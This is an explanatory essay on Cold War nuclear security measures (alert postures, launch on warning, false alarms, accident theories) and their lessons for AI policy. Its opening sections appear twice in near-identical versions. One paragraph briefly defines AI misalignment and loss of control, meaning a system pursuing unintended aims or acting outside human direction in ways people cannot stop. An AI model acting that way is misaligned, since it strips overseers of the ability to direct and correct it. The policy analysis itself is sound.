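# Cold War security measures that raised nuclear accident and escalation risk, and what they suggest for AI policy

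## Why could a measure that made nuclear forces more secure also make them more dangerous?

For roughly four decades, the United States and the Soviet Union kept nuclear weapons ready for use against each other, and each tried hard to ensure that a surprise attack could not disarm it. They held bombers and missiles on constant alert, prepared to fire on a warning of attack, kept much about their weapons secret, and built new ones quickly. Several of these measures also raised the chance that a weapon would explode by accident or that the two countries would end up in a war neither intended. This history interests people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) policy because AI companies and governments also feel pressure to guard against rivals while handling a technology that might do great harm even if no rival acts against them.

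### Deterrence and the second strike

Nuclear deterrence means discouraging an attack by ensuring that the attacker would suffer unacceptable retaliation. This requires weapons that still work after the enemy has struck. Strategists therefore distinguish a first strike, which opens a war and tries to destroy the other side's weapons before they can be launched, from a second strike, which is retaliation by the surviving forces. A country with many bombs can still have a weak second strike if few of them would be usable after a first strike.

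*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) is the classic statement of the problem. Albert Wohlstetter was an analyst at RAND, a research organization that did much of its work for the US Air Force, and he was arguing against the view that two nuclear powers deter each other more or less automatically. One commentator had supposed that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter answered that even if the Air Force spread the bombers over ten sites and gave each one a very strong shelter, a bomber's chance of surviving the attack on it would be about one in a million. Buying more bombers would not solve the problem, because the Soviet Union could destroy them for much less than they cost. A squadron cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, and a single missile costing perhaps sixteen million might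 destroy it on the ground. Allowing for missiles that failed or missed, he put the attacker's cost advantage at ten to one or better.

Missiles made this worse because they left less time to respond. A bomber took hours to fly between the two countries, and radar could detect it on the way, but an intercontinental missile took about half an hour. In that time the United States had to detect the missile, decide that it was real, reach the president and get its aircraft into the air. In the mid-1950s American bombers averaged 31 hours of flying a month, about four percent of the time, so nearly all of them were on the ground at any given moment. RAND's *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* concluded that a fairly modest number of Soviet missiles could give Moscow high confidence of eliminating most of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force command that ran the bombers, and it called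 a vulnerable SAC "an urgent invitation."

With hindsight, the fear looks overdone, at least as a forecast for the 1960s. According to The Defense Post (2024), the balance was not so delicate, because the Minuteman missile and the submarine-launched Polaris, which arrived from 1960 onwards, soon gave the United States forces that could survive an attack. Wohlstetter had expected both to survive well, but he was less sure that an order could reach a submarine.

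But he also saw that higher alert, dispersal and mobility raised the risk of an unintended war, even as they made a deliberate Soviet attack less attractive. He thought the added risk was smaller than the reduction in the risk of deliberate attack but still significant, and he called this "a very unpleasant interaction."

### The always/never problem

The political scientist Peter Feaver called this tension the "always/never dilemma". Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and they must never detonate or launch otherwise. In testimony to the US Senate, Feaver (2017) placed this dilemma at the heart of nuclear command and control and warned that any fix may have side effects that people understand only after thoroughly exercising the system. A paper by Vipin Narang for the Institute for Security and Technology (2020) describes it as a balance between positive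 control (the weapons are usable when wanted) and negative control (they are unusable at all other times).

Making a warhead less likely to arm by accident can also make it less likely to arm when the crew wants it to. Suppose a warhead's firing circuit runs through one switch, which is meant to stay open in storage and transport and close only on the right signal. The switch could close by accident, in a fire or a plane crash, or it could stick open when the crew tries to arm the weapon. Suppose, for illustration, that each failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000. If a second switch is added in series, so that current flows only when both are closed, and the switches fail independently, the chance of accidental arming falls to 1 in 1,000,000. But the chance of a dud roughly doubles, to 1 in 500, because the weapon now fails if either switch sticks open. Wiring the switches in parallel, so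 that either one completes the circuit, makes duds very rare but roughly doubles the chance of accidental arming.

On those invented numbers, a second switch in series is a good trade, because it makes accidental arming a thousand times less likely and adds only one dud per thousand weapons. I suspect any commander would object mainly to the extra duds. The calculation also assumes that the switches fail independently, but one fire can melt both.

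## Why could a measure that made nuclear forces more secure also make them more dangerous?

For roughly four decades, the United States and the Soviet Union each worked hard to ensure that a surprise attack could not disarm it. They kept nuclear bombers and missiles on constant alert, prepared to fire if warned of an attack, kept much about their weapons secret, and built new ones quickly. Several of these measures also raised the chance of a weapon exploding by accident or of an inadvertent war, meaning one that neither side intended. This history interests people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) policy because AI companies and governments also feel pressure to guard against rivals while handling a technology that might do great harm without any rival's help.

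### Deterrence and the second strike

Nuclear deterrence means discouraging an attack by making sure that retaliation would do the attacker too much harm for the attack to be worthwhile. Retaliation requires weapons that still work after the enemy has hit them. Strategists therefore distinguish a first strike, which opens a war and tries to destroy the other side's weapons before they can be launched, from a second strike, which is retaliation by whatever forces survive. A country with many bombs can still have a poor second strike if few of them would survive a first strike.

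*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) is the classic statement of the problem. Albert Wohlstetter was an analyst at RAND, a research organization that did much of its work for the US Air Force. He argued that two nuclear powers do not automatically deter each other. One commentator had supposed that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter answered that even if the Air Force kept the bombers in very strong shelters at ten separate sites, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack on it. Buying more bombers also favored the attacker, because a squadron cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, and a single missile costing perhaps sixteen million might destroy it on the ground. Allowing for missiles that failed or missed, he put the attacker's cost advantage at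 ten to one or better.

Intercontinental missiles made this worse by cutting the warning time. A missile took about half an hour to fly between the two countries, while a bomber took hours and radar could detect it on the way. In that half hour, American forces had to detect the missile, decide that it was real, reach the president and get the bombers into the air. In the mid-1950s American bombers averaged 31 hours of flying a month, about four percent of the time, so nearly all of them were on the ground at any given moment. RAND's *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* called a vulnerable Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force command that ran the bombers, "an urgent invitation" and concluded that a fairly modest number of Soviet missiles could give Moscow high confidence of eliminating most of it.

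With hindsight, the fear looks exaggerated, at least as a forecast for the 1960s. The Defense Post (2024) judges that the balance was not so delicate, because the Minuteman missile and the submarine-launched Polaris, which arrived from 1960 onwards, soon gave the United States forces that could survive an attack. Wohlstetter had expected both missiles to survive well, but he was less sure that orders could reach a submarine.

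But he also saw that higher alert, dispersal and mobility, while making a deliberate Soviet attack less attractive, raised the risk of an unintended war by an amount that was smaller but, he thought, still significant. He called this "a very unpleasant interaction."

### The always/never problem

Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and they must never detonate or launch otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this tension the always/never dilemma. In testimony to the US Senate, Feaver (2017) called it central to nuclear command and control and warned that any fix may have side effects that people understand only after thoroughly exercising the system. Vipin Narang (2020), in a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the same tension as a balance between positive control (the weapons are usable when wanted) and negative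 control (they are unusable at all other times).

Guarding against one kind of failure in a nuclear weapon can make another kind more likely. Suppose a warhead's firing circuit runs through one switch, which should stay open in storage and transport and close only on the right signal. The switch could close by mistake in a fire or a plane crash, or it could stay open when the crew wants to arm the weapon. Assume, for illustration, that each failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Adding a second switch in series, so that current flows only if both close, cuts the chance of accidental arming to 1 in 1,000,000 if the switches fail independently. But the weapon is now a dud if either switch sticks open, so the chance of a dud roughly doubles, to 1 in 500. If the switches are instead wired in parallel, so that either one completes the circuit, the chance of a dud falls to 1 in 1,000,000 and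 the chance of accidental arming roughly doubles, to 1 in 500.

With those invented numbers, adding a second switch in series produces one extra dud per thousand weapons but makes accidental arming a thousand times less likely. That calculation generously assumes the switches fail independently, when a single fire can melt both. An officer whose job is to destroy targets on order also has reason to worry about duds first. In The American Scholar's *On the Brink*, the political scientist Scott Sagan describes how engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which designed safety systems for American warheads, got better devices into the arsenal, often despite opposition from senior Air Force officers and civilians who feared a loss of readiness.

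The same conflict affected the procedures for using the weapons. *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014) reports that Bruce Blair, who studied both countries' command systems, found that steps to speed up deliberate use competed with steps to prevent aberrant use, especially in a crisis.

### Four dangers

"Nuclear accident" is a loose phrase. It covers at least four dangers, and a measure that reduces one of them can increase another.

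The simplest risk is accidental detonation, in which a fire, crash or electrical fault sets off a weapon that nobody meant to use. Other things being equal, this risk grows with the number of weapons and how often crews move them.

Spreading weapons out and giving local commanders more say over them makes it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation by killing a few leaders. It also lets more people start a war through unauthorized use, which means firing a weapon without a valid order. Wohlstetter worried about aberrant individuals "quite low in the echelon of command."

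A warning of nuclear attack may be a false alarm. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) described the choice such a warning presents to a government whose missiles can react within fifteen minutes. It can fire, and perhaps start a war by mistake, or wait, and perhaps lose its missiles to a real attack.

The Air Force found a partial solution for bombers. Under the "fail-safe" rule that SAC adopted, bombers sent up on a doubtful warning turned back unless they received a specific order to continue. If their orders had been to attack unless recalled, a plane with a dead radio would have gone on to start the war by itself. Suppose 500 bombers took off and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing the recall (these numbers are also invented). The chance that at least one would fly on is about 5 percent per false alarm, and about 63 percent over twenty alarms. Under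 the fail-safe rule, a dead radio would only remove one bomber from the retaliation. Wohlstetter thought this was an excellent tradeoff, and it shows that safety and security don't always conflict. The rule couldn't be applied to missiles, because he knew of no dependable way to call one back.

The fourth danger is escalation through misreading, in which one side's precautions look to the other like preparations for attack. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether two perfectly rational players could end up at war this way, each fearing what the other fears. Wohlstetter saw this danger in the Thor and Jupiter missiles that the United States was placing in Europe. They were so close to Soviet forces that they might not survive to retaliate, but they would be potent in a first strike, so Soviet planners might well misread why they were there. Schelling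 noted that standing down is also risky, because if both countries go on extraordinary alert in a crisis, whichever relaxes first exposes itself to the other.

Schelling also made the best argument that security measures can reduce the danger of accidental war. He wrote that wars are caused by decisions rather than accidents. Keeping armed bombers in the air might well produce more crashes than keeping them on the runway. But a president who knows that some bombers are airborne and safe from attack has less reason to act on ambiguous evidence, and Soviet leaders who know this have less reason to fear a hasty American attack. Schelling therefore distinguished systems prone to accidents from systems prone to accidental war.

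Some measures protected a nuclear force by giving leaders time to decide. A submarine that the enemy cannot find, for example, does not have to fire at once. Other measures depended on launching before the enemy's warheads arrived, which left leaders little time. Both kinds made a surprise attack less likely to succeed, but only the second made the country depend on its warning system being right. This largely explains why a measure that increased security could also increase danger.

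### Two theories of accidents

Sociologists and organization theorists have two well-known views on how far careful people can get rid of such dangers. Both views came from studying civilian as well as military technology.

Charles Perrow, a sociologist, developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* describes the two system properties behind the theory, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see. A tightly coupled system has no slack, so a failure in one part spreads before anybody can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a department can find a substitute for an absent teacher, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple. Perrow argued that in a system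 with both properties, small failures will sooner or later combine into a large one, whatever the operators do. Such an accident is "normal" in the sense that it is inherent in the system, even if it is rare.

Four failures coincided at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could have handled any one of them alone. Faced with all four, they read correct but misleading instruments, followed their training, and made matters worse. Perrow classed nuclear weapons and military early warning as both complex and tightly coupled systems. He doubted the usual remedy of adding warnings and safeguards, arguing in *Normal Accidents* that they add complexity and can create new kinds of accident.

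High reliability theory is more hopeful. The research began in the mid-1980s at the University of California, Berkeley, according to Roberts's *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. She and her colleagues studied what organizations that do hazardous work with very few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, had in common. The traits they identified included making safety a real priority, training constantly, worrying about small failures, and respecting the people on the spot who know the equipment. They also thought that backup systems help, because overlapping parts can make a reliable whole out of unreliable components.

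In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan used declassified American archives to test the two theories against each other. If the high reliability theorists were right, the records should show that the nuclear commands put safety first, benefited from their backups and learned from their mistakes. If Perrow was right, the records should show safety competing with other goals, backups sometimes causing trouble, and blame-shifting and poor reporting hindering learning. Sagan found the second pattern. Perrow's theory had dealt mainly with the structure of systems, and Sagan added that the services and offices that ran the weapons had interests of their own, which often took priority over safety.

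A later case in his American Scholar review illustrates the problem with backups. In 2007 an Air Force crew flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, believing the missiles were conventional. Several people could have checked, but each assumed that somebody else would.

Sagan wrote that political leaders had asked the commands "to do the impossible," and that the commands had done better than anyone should reasonably have expected, so he did not blame the trouble on incompetence. Milan reproduces the passage from the book in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*.

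Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that both theories define their terms too vaguely to settle the argument between them, so Sagan's near misses can be read as evidence of either luck or robust defences. They also object to sorting whole industries by complexity and coupling, because engineers choose how tightly to couple a design. They argue that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. Borrie thinks that nuclear control systems must be tightly coupled for deterrence to work. That seems too strong, because Schelling's survivable forces preserve deterrence while allowing looser coupling, though they don't protect against a faulty switch.

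### From nuclear weapons to AI

A government or company adopts a security-first policy mainly to stop a rival from attacking, stealing or getting ahead, and secondarily to prevent accidents. Risk is accident-dominated when failures of one's own system account for more of the expected harm (probability times damage) than a rival's deliberate acts.

A security-first policy can be worthwhile even when accidents are the larger danger, because its value depends on how much it changes each risk. For example, a lock that greatly reduces theft and barely affects accidents is worth having. A policy does net harm when it adds more expected harm from accidents than it removes from rivals. This is more likely when an accident could be as destructive as an attack, as with nuclear weapons, where a mistaken war might kill as many people as a deliberate one.

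In the discussion of AI, misalignment means that a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Loss of control means that a system acts outside human direction in ways people cannot readily stop or reverse. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them has the model.

An AI company that fears a rival will steal its weights or finish a better system first has reasons for secrecy and speed, as Cold War planners did. But secrecy and speed will not protect the company if its own system is misaligned, and they may leave fewer people and less time to find the fault. Nuclear weapons are one of the few technologies that rival states have managed for decades under this kind of pressure, with catastrophe as a possible result. Opened archives now let historians check some of what officials said about safety at the time against what happened.

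## Why did the United States plan to launch its missiles on warning?

The Minuteman missile eased the fears that Wohlstetter had raised, because it sat in a hardened underground silo that an inaccurate Soviet missile would probably miss. But a silo can't move, and around 1970 American officials began to expect Soviet missiles accurate enough to hit one. They worried most about the very large SS-9. If Soviet engineers fitted it with several accurate warheads, each aimed at a different target, one SS-9 could destroy several Minutemen. According to the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that gets American records declassified, the Defense Department expected this threat by the mid-1970s, while intelligence officials expected it no earlier than the late 1970s.

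Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense, made the best-known case for alarm about a Soviet first strike. One of his critics, speaking to WGBH, recalled charts in which two Soviet warheads reliably destroyed a Minuteman missile carrying three, so the attacker destroyed more warheads than it used. In a crisis, the argument went, Soviet leaders might find striking first irresistible.

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors report an attack and before the first warhead lands. It was a cheap answer to accurate enemy warheads, because their accuracy doesn't matter if the silos are empty when they arrive. Officials often called it "launch under attack", and the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two terms identically, though Strategic Air Command sometimes used "launch under attack" only for a launch that waited for confirmation.

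### From sensor to launch

The first radars built to detect Soviet missiles entered service in the early 1960s and gave about fifteen minutes' notice, half of a missile's flight time. In the early 1970s, satellites that detected the heat of rocket engines raised the notice to nearly thirty minutes.

Satellites gave earlier warning than radar, but with less information about where the missiles would land. *MX Missile Basing*, a 1981 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment on where to put the new MX missile, described what each could show. Satellites could count the launches and identify the types of missile almost at once. Several minutes later, they could roughly indicate whether the attack was heading only for the central states, where the silos were, or for the coasts as well. Only radar, about fifteen minutes after launch, could predict the points of impact well enough to show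 which silo fields and cities were in danger.

The missiles also needed time to launch and climb. RAND analysts estimated in 1975 that Minutemen would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. A McDonnell Douglas study had allowed eleven minutes for the launch crews alone, but Bruce Blair, who served on a crew from 1972 to 1974, says they needed three at most.

If officers waited for the radars and the missiles needed seven minutes to get clear, about eight minutes remained to judge the evidence, find the president and get an order. In a passage from his memoirs that appears in Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012), Robert Gates, later defense secretary, gave a similar estimate of three to seven minutes for the president's decision. A missile from a submarine could leave even less time. The physicist Richard Garwin,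 in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Garwin, 1987* (1987), estimated that one would reach the silo fields in ten or fifteen minutes.

### From a briefing to the war plan

In June 1959 Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor who advised the White House on science, told President Eisenhower that infrared sensors could give enough warning to fire American missiles before Soviet ones destroyed them. Planners at the National Security Council had doubts. Missiles, unlike bombers, could not be recalled, so the planners considered it "essential" not to fire them on a false warning.

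In 1961, his first year as defense secretary, Robert McNamara told a senator that fifteen minutes would be long enough to assess a warning, confer with the president and launch all the alert bombers and some of the missiles. But he didn't want to launch on warning. When General Bernard Schriever cited launch on warning as a reason to buy warning satellites, McNamara was furious, according to a witness. He said the United States would never do it while he and President Kennedy were in office, even if that required 10,000 Minuteman missiles. In August 1962 he ruled against the satellites, partly because hardened silos made early warning less important. But that autumn the secretary of the Air Force told Kennedy that crews could launch all of the first twenty Minutemen within thirty seconds once the missiles were on normal alert.

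By 1968 SAC's planners were calling "fire on warning" the best military answer to the threat that Soviet submarines would explode warheads above the silos to keep the Minuteman missiles from launching. They considered the policy politically unacceptable, but thought objections might fade as sensors improved. The Office of Technology Assessment later found that this kind of attack would take hundreds of megatons a minute against the MX missile and was not an important threat.

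In public, officials still rejected launch on warning. In 1969 some senators who opposed missile defences suggested it as another way to protect the missiles in their silos, and Nixon's White House wanted to dismiss the idea as "dangerous and irresponsible." A year later Gerard Smith, the chief American arms control negotiator, told his Soviet counterparts that relying on fallible sensors would increase the risk of unwanted war. He quoted Defense Secretary Melvin Laird's hope that no administration would ever adopt the strategy. But Blair recalls practising it "a hundred times" as a launch officer in the early 1970s.

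Officials then came to want ambiguity about launch on warning. At a National Security Council meeting in December 1975, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and senior Pentagon officials preferred that Moscow not know whether the United States had such a policy. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, saw no disadvantage in looking irrational.

The option to launch under attack entered the U.S. war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), under President Carter. A 1978 Pentagon study found that a credible ability to launch under attack might strengthen deterrence but was no substitute for missiles that could survive a strike. The study also objected that although a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes, "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so." Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, backed the option as an interim measure. A version using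 only Minuteman missiles was in the plan by 1 October 1979, and planners added bombers and submarine missiles in the 1980s.

Ronald Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 13 (NSDD-13), *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy*, left US policy on launching missiles on warning ambiguous. The National Archives' *NARA and Declassification* dates the directive to October 1981. Reagan said the policy would remain "not to rely on" launching irrevocably on warning, but he also required that Soviet planners remain strongly uncertain about what the United States would do. Bombers had to be ready to take off on warning, and the directive kept the option of launching missiles on warning in the war plan.

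Launching on warning might not have worked. In mid-1981 Pentagon analysts examined a hypothetical attack that began with submarine missiles against American command posts and communications. They estimated that only 3.5 minutes might pass between the first missile leaving the water and the first attacks on that network. No combination of systems and procedures was fast enough, and the analysts called the probability of assured execution "extremely low."

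### Brown and Garwin against Odom and Nitze

Brown had set out his argument in 1970, when he was president of Caltech and a member of the American arms control delegation. If the United States could launch on "unambiguous" warning, he wrote, a Soviet attack on the Minuteman fields would become "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition, because the Soviet warheads might hit empty silos while the American missiles were already on their way to Soviet targets. Brown conceded that the tactic was not certain to work, and he wanted the capability more than a doctrine committing the country to use it. Garwin, too, saw launch under attack as a way to strengthen deterrence. War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option* makes much the same case today. It argues that launch on attack is an option rather than a posture, and that its main purpose is to deter an attack by keeping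 the Russian president unsure whether the silos will be empty.

William Odom, an Army officer on Carter's national security staff, thought the option "most unwise." He had recently dealt with false warnings. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) describes how the military command center put him on an emergency call at four in the morning on 3 October because a West Coast radar indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine missile was about to land off Oregon. Five days later, in the memorandum *Launch From Under Attack* (White House, 1979), he asked his boss, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to have Brown withdraw the option.

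Odom gave four reasons. First, the warning system could not establish that the missile fields were under attack, and the Soviet Union would probably attack and disable it anyway. Second, the targets made little sense. They were mostly silos that would already be empty, and hitting them would achieve little beyond provoking a major Soviet response. Third, if the president ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, the explosions from the first salvo would destroy many of the incoming American warheads. Fourth, if the option leaked, it would look like an admission of strategic inferiority. Brzezinski probably did not pursue the matter further.

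The second objection is hard to answer, and Garwin eventually came close to agreeing with it. In the 1987 interview he said that after a first strike the Soviet Union would have its remaining missiles ready to fire as soon as it detected an American launch. An American salvo therefore couldn't disarm the Soviet Union by destroying those missiles in their silos. It could still do enormous damage elsewhere, which may be enough for deterrence.

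Nitze's opposition is more surprising, since he had done so much to publicize the silos' vulnerability. In 1970 he saw three ways to deal with it: build a first-strike capability, launch on warning, or abandon land-based missiles and move entirely to sea. He thought launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, though he admitted the country might be forced into it.

Brown was mainly concerned with what a Soviet planner would believe before deciding to attack, while Odom and Nitze focused on what an American president would do after an alarm. Both arguments can be right. By the time a warning reaches the president, launching can't deter the attack, because deterrence has either already failed or, if the alarm is false, is still working. Launching would let the United States use some missiles it would otherwise lose in a real attack, but it would start a war if the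 alarm were false.

This suggests keeping the capability as a bluff. The RAND analysts came close to recommending that in 1975. They wanted the technical ability for its deterrent value, opposed announcing it, and did not think saving the silo missiles was important enough to require using it. But such a bluff requires real crews, drills and a launch option in the war plan. Blair (2020) argues in *Loose Cannons* that the American posture has its own momentum and pressures a president to carry out prepared plans, so that he might be "the steamrolled party" in a confrontation.

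### How far should a president trust a warning?

How far to believe an alarm depends on the quality of the sensor and also on how likely an attack was before the alarm went off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 1 million. A sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. Over a million days there would be about one real attack, which the sensor would almost certainly report, and about 1,000 false alarms. A given warning would therefore have about a 0.1 percent chance of being real. By Bayes' rule:

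P(attack given warning) = (0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.001

If a second sensor of the same quality works on a different principle and fails independently, both would give a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days, about as often as an attack occurs. If both signal an attack, the warning is real about half the time.

A crisis also changes how likely a warning is to be real. If the daily chance of attack rises to 1 in 1,000, a warning from one sensor alone is real about half the time. The president believes the warning more because he already thought an attack was more likely, even though the sensor is no more accurate than before. His estimate of that likelihood is largely a guess.

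| Invented example: chance that a warning is real | Quiet day (attack chance 1 in 1 million) | Crisis day (attack chance 1 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.1% | 50% |
| Two independent sensors | 50% | 99.9% |
| Two sensors, with 1 in 10 of the first one's false alarms also appearing on the second | 1% | 91% |

The bottom row shows how much the result depends on the sensors' false alarms being independent. The McDonnell Douglas analysts called the probability of simultaneous false alarms from two different kinds of sensor "infinitesimal." That is true only if the false alarms have no common cause, and different kinds of sensor may still feed the same computer or the same overworked officer. The invented false alarm rate is also lower than officials expected at the time. Lawrence Lynn, an analyst on Nixon's staff, reported in 1969 that half the initial reports from one type of radar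 were false, and that the new satellite might produce one false alarm a year, nearly three times the rate assumed here.

Nitze thought a crisis was the worst time for launch on warning, even though a warning is most likely to be true then. A sensible president would dismiss a lone alarm on a quiet day, but in a crisis he might act on it, with an even chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake. The table assumes that the false alarm rate stays the same in a crisis, although forces on alert may behave in unusual ways and set off more false alarms.

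How sure he needs to be depends on what he loses by waiting. Suppose that starting a nuclear war by mistake would be 100 times as bad as losing the silo missiles in a real attack (another invented number). He should then launch only if the chance that the attack is real exceeds about 99 percent. In a crisis, two fully independent sensors would meet that standard, but the pair in the bottom row, which are not quite independent, would not. If submarines can retaliate anyway, losing the silos matters less, so he needs to be even more certain before launching.

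### Other ways to protect the missiles

The United States had alternatives, but most of them cost more. A Congressional Research Service brief from the early 1980s mentioned stronger silos, missiles carried by aircraft, deep underground bases, missile defences, small submarines and a system of many shelters. It put launching on warning under "Low Cost Alternatives", along with deciding that land-based missiles were invulnerable.

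In the shelter system, each MX missile would move among 23 shelters, and the Soviet Union, not knowing which one held the missile, would have to attack them all. The planned 4,600 shelters would cost $43.5 billion to build and run for ten years, in 1980 dollars. But the Office of Technology Assessment projected that the Soviet Union could aim 7,000 warheads at them by 1990, in which case the United States would need 8,250 shelters, at a cost of $62.4 billion. By 1995 it might need 12,500. The system also depended on keeping the missiles' locations secret, so a breakthrough in Soviet detection could make it ineffective.

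Small submarines looked better, because the office could find no existing or foreseeable technology that would let the Soviet Union attack them effectively. It sketched a fleet of 51, each carrying four missiles, for about $39 billion including operations until 2000. But shipyard capacity was a problem, and the first boat would realistically not be ready before 1990. Relying on launch under attack might cost about half as much as the shelters, and the missiles could go into existing silos as they came off the production line.

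The physicist Frank von Hippel has argued that the main advantage of launch under attack is its low cost and the main disadvantage is the risk of accidental launch. A reply published by the Arms Control Association objects that keeping silo missiles off alert would also be cheap, so officials must have kept them on alert for deterrence. This is a fair point about alert, but it doesn't address the 1981 comparison, in which launching under attack was the cheapest way to keep land-based missiles usable once the Soviet Union could hit them.

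The simplest alternative was to ride out the attack and rely on a second strike, which the United States could do without buying anything new because it already had submarines at sea. Nitze's critic complained that the vulnerability charts left out perhaps 600 submarine missiles. Those who wanted silo missiles as well replied that a president who could threaten only Soviet cities might not be believed. NDU Press (2025) still makes a version of this argument, and adds that an enemy would have to use many warheads to attack silos scattered across five states. This is a case for having silo missiles, and perhaps for protecting them, but it doesn't show that a president should fire them before he knows what has happened.

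### What the Soviet Union planned

Much less is known about Soviet policy, because few documents are available. By the late 1960s and early 1970s, Soviet planners were apparently considering three options: striking first if an attack seemed imminent, launching on warning, and retaliating after being hit. They doubted that striking first would work because American forces were too dispersed to destroy, and senior officials initially ruled out launching on warning because Soviet warning systems were too poor.

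Soviet representatives nonetheless talked as if launch on warning were obvious. Georgy Arbatov, who ran the main Soviet institute for American studies, told a White House official around 1969 that neither side would wait if warned of an attack, and that each would empty its silos. In April 1970 the chief Soviet arms negotiator raised the possibility of firing before an enemy attack landed. When Smith objected, a Soviet general told his American counterpart that, as a military man, he should already know the answer.

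Later evidence is mixed on whether the Soviet Union planned to launch on warning. American intelligence told Carter that as much as 70 percent of the Soviet land-based missile force could be ready to launch in about three minutes. That looks like preparation for launch on warning. But Pavel Podvig, an expert on Soviet forces, says the missiles could launch in 2.5 to 3 minutes after withstanding a nuclear strike, so their speed could also serve a policy of riding out an attack. Blair argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet planning as the sensors improved, while Podvig has argued that the Soviet Union never had such a posture. Neither claim is settled, and American planners at the time had less evidence than historians do now.

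### The postures in 2025 and 2026

The United States can still launch its missiles on warning. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in late 2025, Dumbacher explains that the missiles are ready to launch promptly on the president's order, but he is not required to give it, and current policy also lets him ride out an attack. The Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launch under attack. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* estimates that 400 American warheads are on land-based missiles and 970 are on submarines, so most of the missile force does not depend on a quick decision.

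Dumbacher also discusses a proposal to let the president decide under attack but have the military carry out the order at a set later time. The delay would leave time to discover a mistake, though she thinks concerns about deterrence and allied confidence make adoption unlikely. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) went further, recommending that the United States remove launch on warning from its war plans and take its silo missiles off alert. Strategic Command relies instead on procedures for preventing and managing warning errors. Hayes (2026) summarizes them in *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3* and suggests that nuclear-armed states share such procedures with one another as a minimum first step.

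The evidence for Russia is older. The National Security Archive interprets Vladimir Putin's October 2018 remarks as a strong sign that Russia would strike back on warning of an attack. Russia has also kept missiles ready to fire within minutes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' 2015 report *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*.

China's launch policy seems to be changing the most. Gebara (2026) told Congress that China was shifting towards launch on warning, which he called an "early-warning counterstrike posture", and had probably loaded more than 100 of its new missile silos. China's official policy is never to use nuclear weapons first. Wikipedia's *Launch on warning* reports that editions of an important Chinese military text have implied that this is compatible with launch on warning, presumably because the enemy would already have fired, though that assumes the warning is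 true. In 2016 the Union of Concerned Scientists urged the United States to give up prompt launch, partly in the hope of influencing China's choice, and pointed out that false alarms are more common when a warning system is new.

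## What happened when warning systems reported attacks that were not there?

On 5 October 1960, a new American radar in Greenland reported dozens of Soviet missiles heading for North America. According to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, the report sent NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that assessed such warnings, to its highest level of alert. The radar had detected the moon rising over Norway. A radar measures distance by timing an echo, and an echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds to return. If the radar has sent out more pulses by then, its computer can match the late echo to a more recent pulse and place the moon a few thousand miles away. Officers quickly realized the warning was false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). An attack would also have been oddly timed, since Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev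 was in New York for the United Nations General Assembly.

### How an alarm moved up the chain

By 1979 satellites were watching for launches as well, and NORAD shared its warnings with three other command posts: SAC's in Nebraska, the Pentagon's National Military Command Center, and a backup to the Pentagon's in Maryland. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) described for the Senate how officers handled a doubtful signal. Duty officers first held a missile display conference, a call to decide whether the signal was a threat. If it might be, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and commanders began protecting aircraft that an attack might catch on the ground. The last step was a missile attack conference, which would include the president, though nobody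 had ever called one.

Display conferences were routine, partly because the satellites could mistake other heat sources, in the atmosphere or on the ground, for rocket engines. In 1979 officers held 1,544 routine conferences and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats, or one possible threat about every two and a half days. NORAD's own computers also produced false messages. NORAD's spokesmen thought this happened two or three times a year, but nobody kept records before June 1980.

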